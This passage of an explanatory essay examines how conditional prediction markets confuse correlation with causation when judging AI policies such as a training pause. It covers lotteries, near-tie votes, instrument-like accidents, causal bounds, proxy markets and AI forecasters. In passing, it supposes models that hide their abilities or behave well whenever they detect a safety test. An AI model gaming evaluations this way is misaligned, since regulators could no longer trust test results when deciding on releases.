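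The method also works in the pause example. If the sign has appeared, the prices just before the decision will be 20% given a pause and 30% given no pause. If it hasn't, they will be 2% and 4%. Weighted by the 20% chance of a sign, the prices average 5.6% given a pause and 9.2% given no pause, the same as with a full lottery. Alexander wasn't sure whether his method would work for a policy that is more effective in some conditions than in others. It does here, even though a pause does much more good after a sign.

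But this depends on traders seeing the sign before the decision. Alexander acknowledges that something could happen at the last minute, or that voters might act on private knowledge that no statistic has captured yet. He thinks such cases may be rare, but they may be common with AI. If only the government and the laboratory know about the sign, the prices just before the decision will still be 14.9% and 7.0%, and bets on those prices will give the same figures, while a lottery would still give the right answer.

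Elections also have dates, while a vote on a pause may never take place. Suppose legislators always vote if a sign appears but only 10% of the time if it doesn't, and the organiser refunds all bets if there is no vote. The sign then appears in 71% of the worlds where bets are not refunded, and the bets on later prices settle at 14.9% and 22.6%. As with random rejection, the effect is real, but it applies to an unusually dangerous set of worlds.

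Finally, bets on a price give people a reason to move that price. Someone holding 10,000 contracts on the final pause price would gain $500 by raising it five cents, and if there was no pause, she would get back the money she spent raising it. Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment suggests that a price change of that size could last in a small market. A government that will decide on the day can ignore the second pair of markets and use the first. The second pair is more useful to people who must plan early, such as a laboratory deciding whether to build a data centre.

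### AI choices that could be drawn by lot

Lotteries are much more practical when a policy applies to many companies or products separately. Suppose a regulator can inspect only 20 of 100 AI companies this year. It has to leave out 80 however it chooses, and a lottery keeps companies from predicting whether they will be inspected. Traders could bet on the average number of serious incidents per company in each group, inspected and uninspected. Both groups will exist, so all the bets stand and the organiser doesn't have to refund bets or enlarge payouts.

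Several other AI decisions have this form. A laboratory that releases a model in stages could pick the first customers at random. A funder that can't fund every good AI safety proposal could draw lots among those it rates about equally. A government phasing in a reporting rule across all industries could draw lots to decide which must comply first. An agency enforcing the waiting period that Amodei proposed could randomly assign each new model a wait of 60 or 90 days. In each case, the decision maker can accept any result of the lottery, so traders have good reason to believe it will follow the result.

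The trial doesn't have to be large enough to measure the effect of inspections reliably, because it only has to settle the bets. If serious incidents are rare, 20 inspected companies may have none this year, whether or not inspections work. Traders who understand the industry would still have a reason to price the difference they expect. But they would learn little from the result, and it might take years to tell whether their forecasts were any good.

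A global pause offers none of these advantages. It applies to everyone at once, so there is no group without a pause to compare against. A government that let a coin flip rule out a pause after a frightening test result would probably lose power once the public found out, and traders would know this. Even dynomight, after recommending lotteries, hoped that NATO would not use one to decide whether to impose a no-fly zone.

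Small lotteries aren't a reliable guide to the effects of a large policy. If one of ten laboratories pauses by lot, its customers can move to the other nine, and its rivals may speed up. The trial might then show no fall in total risk, or even a rise, when a pause by all ten would have reduced it. A trial of inspections could also mislead. If uninspected companies take more care because they might be next, the difference between the two groups will be smaller than the full effect of the inspection program. Comparing 60-day and 90-day waits is little help in predicting the effect of a two-year pause, during which laboratories could lose staff, governments could change and work could move abroad.

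## Estimating effects without randomizing

Nobody is likely to use a lottery to decide on a global AI pause. Without randomization, estimating the effect of a pause requires an assumption about why the choice was made or how the outcome came about.

### Telling traders what the chooser knows

Hanson's easiest remedies are to publish what the decision maker knows, let insiders trade, and use the prices from just before an announced decision time. If those prices already reflect everything that affects both the choice and the outcome, traders learn nothing new about those factors from the choice, and the conditional probability equals the interventional one.

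In the earlier release example, only the laboratory knew whether its model was dangerous. The price of a disaster given release was 1.2%, although an ordered release carried a 2.8% risk. If the laboratory's staff traded on their test results, the price would move to 10% for a dangerous model and 1% for a safe one, which are the true risks of releasing each.

People with inside information sometimes trade on it. *CausalAlpha* (2026), a study of news and financial markets, cites six accounts that made about $1.2 million on contracts about Iranian military developments before the strikes appeared in the news. But in a market conditional on a pause in AI training, a trader needs to know how dangerous the models are. Knowing only that a government is about to pause training gives her no edge, because every bet in that market already assumes a pause.

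The remedy also works badly if only some of the information becomes public. In the pause example, suppose the government learns of every warning sign, and insiders reveal half of them by trading. If nobody has traded on a sign, either there is none or it is still secret. The correct prices are then 12.0% given a pause and 5.6% given no pause, although imposing a pause would cut the risk from 6.9% to 4.0%. Insiders would have to reveal more than 94% of signs for the price given a pause to be the lower of the two when nobody has traded on a sign.

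A laboratory's employees may also want to push the price. According to Hanson's slides, this does no harm if traders can see the group's net trades and know how strongly it wants to move the price. A group makes the price less accurate when it has both information and a hidden motive, as do employees who have seen the test results and own shares in the company.

Publishing the information avoids that problem, but some of it may be too dangerous to publish. If the warning sign is that a model can design a pathogen, a public summary would have to leave out details that might have persuaded officials to act. According to the Bayesian Investor Blog (2005), Hanson's remedies sounded politically difficult to implement.

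Announcing the decision time helps only if no information that arrives after the last price influences the choice. An agency with emergency powers might order a pause an hour after seeing a test result, and no announced schedule would cover that. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, suggested opening election markets only a week or two before the vote. Hanson replied that this would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

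### Deciding long before the outcome

An organiser can also measure the result well after the choice. For a market on dismissing a chief executive, dynomight suggests betting on the share price two years from now if the dismissal happens within the next month. This rules out reverse causation but not common causes.

Getting a causal estimate this way requires assuming that whatever prompted the choice no longer affects the outcome by the time bets settle. A short recession might meet this condition. In dynomight's counterexample, a billionaire who hates the chief executive has bought the company and is rumoured to be planning to fire the executive and then run the company into the ground. A dismissal would confirm the rumour, so the price given a dismissal would be low even if the chief executive was terrible.

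With AI, the delay would help if a government paused because of a brief media panic over a harmless model, since the panic would not be evidence about the risk in 2035. It would not help if the government paused because testers had found that models hide their abilities, since that discovery would still be evidence of danger years later.

### A separate market for each state of the world

If people know what the confounder is, the organiser can split the markets by it. dynomight describes four markets on a company's shares, one for each combination of dismissal or not and recession or not. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that, by the formula from the umbrella example, weighting such prices by the chance of each state gives P(Y | do(A)).

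In the pause example, if the sign appears, the markets would trade at 20% with a pause and 30% without one. If it doesn't appear, they would trade at 2% and 4%. Pausing looks better in both cases. A fifth market, on whether the sign appears, would supply the weights for averaging these prices into the interventional probabilities, 5.6% with a pause and 9.2% without one. This method doesn't require waiting for the sign or randomizing the decision.

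The formula is correct if the states cover every common cause of the choice and the outcome. Hanson doubted that the reader knew how to apply it to an actual election, and AI policy is no easier. "A warning sign" could mean many things, and a government would react to how bad it was. Say half of all signs are severe and half are mild, with these invented figures:

| | Chance of a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
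|---|---|---|---|
| Severe sign | 90% | 35% | 50% |
| Mild sign | 10% | 5% | 10% |

On average, a pause after a sign still cuts the risk from 30% to 20%. But most pauses now follow severe signs, so the market for worlds with a sign trades at 32% given a pause and 14% given no pause. Even after splitting by sign, a pause looks more than twice as dangerous as no pause.

The organiser could split the markets again by severity, but each additional yes-or-no fact doubles their number, so ten facts make 1,024 combinations. If the chance of a government pause is 14%, a pause combined with any particular set of ten answers has a chance of about 0.014% on average, and hardly anyone will study a contract that is so likely to be voided.

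### Splitting by a consequence

dynomight warns that the organiser must split by the causes of the choice and never by its consequences. The mistake is easy to make, because a consequence of an AI policy can look like useful background information.

For example, a pause might cut the chance that a laboratory trains a certain very powerful model from 80% to 20%. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% when a laboratory trains the model and 1% when none does, with or without a pause, then pausing cuts the risk from 8.2% to 2.8%. Suppose the organiser tries to compare like with like by splitting the markets according to whether a laboratory trains the model. Prices are then 10% if one does and 1% if none does, with or without a pause. The pause seems useless because the split holds training fixed, and the pause reduces risk by making training less likely.

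Splitting by a consequence of the policy can also create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose models are equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and a catastrophe follows in 20% of dangerous cases and no safe ones. A coin flip determines whether there is a pause, and this time pausing doesn't change the risk of catastrophe but does make minor incidents rarer. Without a pause, they occur with 60% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. With a pause, they occur with 30% and 2%. The prices are as follows.

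| Markets cover | Given a pause | Given no pause |
|---|---|---|
| All worlds | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Only worlds with a minor incident | 18.8% | 15.0% |
| Only worlds without one | 8.3% | 6.7% |

An incident is stronger evidence that a model is dangerous if it happens during a pause, because safe models rarely cause incidents then. The absence of an incident is weaker evidence of safety during a pause, because the pause prevents many incidents. Pausing therefore looks harmful both in cases with an incident and in cases without one, even though the choice to pause was made by coin flip and pausing has no effect on the risk.

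Sometimes an organiser can't avoid this problem. If laboratories hurry their training runs when a pause bill reaches the legislature, and an accident during the rush wins votes for the bill, the accident is partly a consequence of the policy and partly a cause of it. Both splitting by the accident and ignoring it distort the comparison.

### Votes that nearly tie

A choice may be nearly random even if nobody planned it that way. In a 2011 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed election markets in which bets stand only if a given party wins by a tiny margin. If voters tend to choose Republicans when war is likely, ordinary conditional prices could make Republicans look responsible for war deaths. But worlds where Republicans barely win should be much like worlds where they barely lose.

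In his derivation, Hanson treats the vote margin as continuous and assumes that the expected outcome under each party, averaged over everything else, changes smoothly with the margin. As the permitted margin shrinks towards zero, the two prices approach averages over the same set of circumstances, and their difference is causal. Six of the 57 US presidential elections with a popular vote had a margin below 1%, so he estimated that a bet on one party winning by less than 1% would have about a 5% chance of paying off.

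Suppose a referendum decides whether to pause AI, and a warning sign makes a close result more likely. If the sign appears in half of the worlds with a near tie, whichever side wins, the prices are 11% given a narrow win for the pause and 17% given a narrow defeat. The six-point difference is a real benefit of the pause, but it is larger than the average benefit of 3.6 points because close votes tend to happen in more dangerous worlds.

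One of Hanson's readers objected on similar grounds that close races are unusual. If a president who once won easily is now barely ahead, he has probably managed the economy badly. Hanson replied that the comparison between parties would still be causal, and that close races are the ones in which a single vote matters. He is right about a voter's decision, but someone planning policy for other circumstances can't assume the effect would be the same.

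In a legislature, the smoothness assumption may fail, because leaders count votes and can often win over the last few members they need. If a warning sign makes this easier, leaders will turn some narrow defeats into narrow wins. Suppose signs precede 70% of narrow wins for a pause but only 30% of narrow defeats. The prices then become 14.6% given a pause and 11.8% given none, and the pause looks harmful again.

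dynomight adds that the narrowness of a result can affect what happens next, for example if a losing candidate disputes a close election and riots follow. A pause that passed by one vote might also work unusually badly, because laboratories would expect the next legislature to repeal it and keep their training teams ready.

### Accidents that change the odds

Some news moves market prices by changing the chance of a decision, but has no other bearing on the outcome. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, used such price movements to test a popular claim that George W. Bush's re-election in 2004 would raise US share prices by about 20%. Several commentators had concluded this from a simple regression, because the price of Bush's re-election contract and the S&P 500 share index had risen and fallen together.

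But economic news affected both Bush's chances and share prices. When a disappointing jobs report came out three weeks before the vote, Bush's contract immediately fell by 1.5 points and S&P futures fell by about 0.5%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz therefore looked for events that changed Bush's chances and could affect share prices only by doing so.

In one such case, the third presidential debate, the contract on Bush's re-election fell by 3 points over three hours while the stock index rose by 0.1%. Allowing for ordinary fluctuations in share prices, this implied that re-electing Bush would change them by between −9.3% and +2.7%, which ruled out the 20% estimate.

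The effect was clearer on election day. Leaked exit polls wrongly suggested that John Kerry would win, and Bush's contract fell from 55 to 30 while the index lost about 1%. Dividing the index's change by the contract's gives an effect of 4%. When the real results came in, the contract rose from 30 to over 90 and the index gained about 1.5%, which gives an effect of 2.5%. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Partisan Impacts on the Economy*, found that Republican victories in presidential elections since 1880 similarly raised share prices by 2% to 3%.

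Wolfers and Zitzewitz also designed a version for conditional markets that doesn't require the accident to happen. Their example is again the 2004 forecast for John Edwards. A sex scandal that hurt only his rival could have given Edwards the nomination even if he hadn't made a successful comeback. Five contracts would show how traders expected such a scandal to change his chance of nomination and his party's vote.

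The same method can be adapted to a pause. Suppose a committee chair who opposes a pause might retire because of illness, and her successor would support one. Her illness is unrelated to how dangerous AI is, and her retirement would raise the chance of a pause by the same amount whether or not there is a warning sign.

| Contract pays $1 if | Price |
|---|---|
| The chair retires | 10¢ |
| There is a pause | 14¢ |
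| The chair retires and there is a pause | 2.4¢ |
| There is a catastrophe | 8.12¢ |
| The chair retires and there is a catastrophe | 0.776¢ |

If the chair retires, the chance of a pause is 2.4/10, or 24%, compared with 14% overall. The risk of catastrophe is 0.776/10, or 7.76%, compared with 8.12%. Raising the chance of a pause by 10 percentage points therefore lowers the risk by 0.36 points, so a pause lowers the risk by 0.36/0.10, or 3.6 points. This is the correct average effect, and estimating it requires no contract on the warning sign.

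The estimate is causal only if the retirement affects the risk solely by changing the chance of a pause. This condition fails if the new chair also doubles the budget for inspecting laboratories, because the estimated effect of the pause would then include the benefits of the inspections. A more dramatic event, such as an election that changes control of the legislature, would change the chance of a pause more, but it would also change many other policies.

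Wolfers and Zitzewitz also warn that the estimate applies only to worlds in which the accident changes the choice. If the retirement raises the chance of a pause by 20 points after a sign and by 5 points otherwise, the estimated benefit is 6 points, because half the additional pauses follow a sign.

Prices would also need to be extremely accurate. If the last contract in the table cost a tenth of a cent more, a pause would appear to raise the risk by 6.4 points. Wolfers and Zitzewitz recognise that this sensitivity could make manipulation very rewarding, and that few traders may want such contracts.

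### What follows without a causal assumption

A sceptic may reject all these assumptions. She can still work out a range for the effect from the prices alone, by the reasoning applied earlier to FutureSearch's forecasts. The worlds that were going to have a pause anyway would still contribute P(A and Y) to the risk if somebody imposed one everywhere. The remaining worlds make up 1 − P(A) of the total, and anywhere from none to all of them could end in catastrophe. Therefore

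P(A and Y) ≤ P(Y | do(A)) ≤ P(A and Y) + 1 − P(A).

*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) gives the same bounds in a slightly different form. In the pause example, the government pauses in 14% of worlds, and 2.08% of worlds have both a pause and a catastrophe. The risk under an imposed pause is therefore at least 2.1%, and adding the 86% of worlds without a pause gives an upper bound of 88.1%. Another 6.04% of worlds have a catastrophe but no pause, so the risk if a pause is prevented is at least 6.0%, and adding the 14% of worlds with a pause gives an upper bound of 20.0%.

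Together, the extremes mean that a pause could lower the risk by up to 18.0 points or raise it by up to 82.0. Even with more accurate prices, we could not tell which. The range for the effect is always 100 points wide, because the two unknown groups of worlds together make up all worlds. It also always includes zero, so we can never rule out from prices alone that the policy does nothing. *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (2023) notes that, in general, nobody can infer the effect of an intervention from data alone.

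A modest assumption can narrow the range. Suppose everybody agrees that worlds where governments pause are at least as dangerous as other worlds would be under the same policy, whether or not that policy is a pause. The risk under an imposed pause is then at most the conditional price of 14.9%, and the risk without one is at least 7.0%. A pause therefore lowers the risk by at most 18.0 points or raises it by at most 7.8. These bounds rule out the largest increases in risk but don't show whether a pause raises or lowers it. The assumption would be wrong if competent governments were both more likely to pause and better at preventing disasters in other ways.

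Partial knowledge of the confounder may help less than expected. *Bounds on Causal Effects and Application to High Dimensional Data* (2021) derives tighter bounds when people know how common a confounder is but not how it relates to the choice and the outcome. If traders knew only that the warning sign has a 20% chance, the range for a pause would shrink to roughly 3% to 83%, and the range for no pause would stay the same.

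Even the basic bounds assume that an imposed pause works like a chosen one in the worlds that would have paused anyway. If laboratories obeyed their own government but evaded a pause imposed from abroad, the bounds would not apply to the foreign pause. The organiser must also be able to observe the outcome. *The Evaluation of Causal Effects in Studies with an Unobserved Exposure/Outcome Variable* (2012) shows that if nobody can observe it and the organiser has only one proxy for it, the tightest bounds run from zero to 100%. A policymaker who had only a count of reported AI incidents, and made no further assumptions about how reports relate to real incidents, could face bounds that wide.

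### Betting on a proxy

A market could avoid refunds by settling on something other than the outcome. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) gives the example of a company choosing which of two products to make. The manager has private evidence about one of them, such as a trial result. She asks experts to forecast what her evidence shows, pays them by how much they improve on the previous forecast, and then makes whichever product looks better. The payments don't depend on her choice, so nobody gains by manipulating it, and she never has to choose a product she thinks is worse.

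In their setting, every piece of evidence is favourable two-thirds of the time for a product that would succeed and one-third of the time for one that would fail. If success and failure start out equally likely, an expert with favourable evidence gives the product a 67% chance of succeeding. The chance that the manager's evidence is also favourable is

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, or 56%.

The expert should therefore report 56%, and a manager who knows how reliable the evidence is can work back to 67%. The expert's incentive is much weaker than in an ordinary market. Under the quadratic rule, moving the forecast from 50% to 56% earns her an average of 0.6 cents, while moving a forecast of the real outcome from 50% to 67% would earn her 5.6 cents.

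If the manager has no evidence, she can give one expert a share of the profits for revealing his evidence, then ask the others to forecast it. She can also question two experts separately, reward them for agreeing, and penalize those who always give the same answer. Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the version in which the manager has her own evidence, using three software agents as experts. After about five million rounds, the choices were as good as those of a statistical model given all the evidence.

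The method requires each expert's evidence to be independent of the manager's, except that both are related to the outcome. The experts must not collude with whoever supplies the proxy, and the manager must report the proxy honestly. To turn the forecasts into causal estimates, the manager must also know how the proxy relates to what would happen under each option.

An AI regulator deciding whether to allow a release could use a confidential safety test as the proxy. But if the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, an expert who knows this should forecast that it will pass, and the regulator would then read her forecast as evidence that the model is safe. Experts who rely on the same public benchmarks as the regulator would break the independence assumption too, since one flaw in a benchmark would mislead them all. In the simulation, the manager learned how to interpret the forecasts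 by making millions of choices and seeing the results, which no regulator can do with global pauses.

### Asking for the effect itself

An organiser could skip the conditional question and ask forecasters how much a pause would change the risk. But a market can't settle bets on that effect, because nobody observes the same world both with and without the pause.

Another forecaster's answer could stand in for the missing result. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that has some chance of ending after each forecast. It pays all but a few participants according to how close their forecasts were to the last one. The last forecaster has seen the earlier forecasts and has information of her own, so her answer can be a reasonable substitute for the truth.

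*Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that honesty in such a market requires a common prior, meaning everybody would agree if they had the same information. People who forecast AI risk often seem to lack one. An optimist who expects a pessimist to give the final forecast has a reason to give a higher probability than she believes. Even people with the same beliefs might all answer the wrong question. If participants expect the last forecaster to give the conditional probability of 14.9% for a pause, they will earn more by giving it too, although the organiser asked for the interventional probability.

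There is little evidence that this works in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific results would replicate, which the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. Its forecasts were right 75% of the time. But traders had believed that real results would determine their payouts, so the market did not test a design in which traders know their payouts depend only on other people's forecasts. The review compares a market of that kind to a bubble with no fundamental value.

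### More accurate forecasters

AI systems have made good forecasts much cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus contest covering the summer of 2026. That gap was far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, it had been 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes similar progress on another benchmark.

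Greater accuracy doesn't remove confounding, because the misleading prices in the pause example are already perfect conditional forecasts. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who gave the interventional 5.6% for a pause would earn 1.7 cents less on average than one who gave the conditional 14.9%. An AI system trained on such scores would learn to give the higher number.

AI systems may still help, because people can ask them questions that no market could settle. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considered asking an AI forecaster the causal question directly. The experts he spoke to were unenthusiastic, but suggested having it forecast many combinations of circumstances and then comparing cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which would overwhelm human forecasters but which an AI system can work through at modest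 cost. This solves the problem of thin markets but does not reveal a confounder that nobody thought to include. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but of no studies of how well it works.

Such forecasts can be tested only where someone can replay the same situation. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) did this with computer simulations in *ForecastBench-Sim*, replaying each situation about 1,000 times to find the true probabilities. In the strategy game Freeciv, they told 24 AI models one fact about the future and asked how it changed the chance of something else. When the fact mattered, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. No model did better than a simple average that was taken from other games and ignored the fact.

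In a second test, the models read a description of a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people and forecast new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better. The researchers could score these causal forecasts because they ran the simulation with and without vaccination.

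The two tests used different simulations, so they can't show whether models are better at causal questions than at conditional ones. The vaccine test also specified the intervention exactly and gave the models no reason to treat it as evidence about the epidemic. A test closer to the AI policy problem would simulate officials who vaccinate only when they see alarming data, and would require both a conditional and an interventional forecast. Passing it would show only that a model can separate the two forecasts in a world whose rules the researchers wrote. Nobody has a simulator that reliably reproduces how governments, laboratories and advanced AI systems would respond to a pause.
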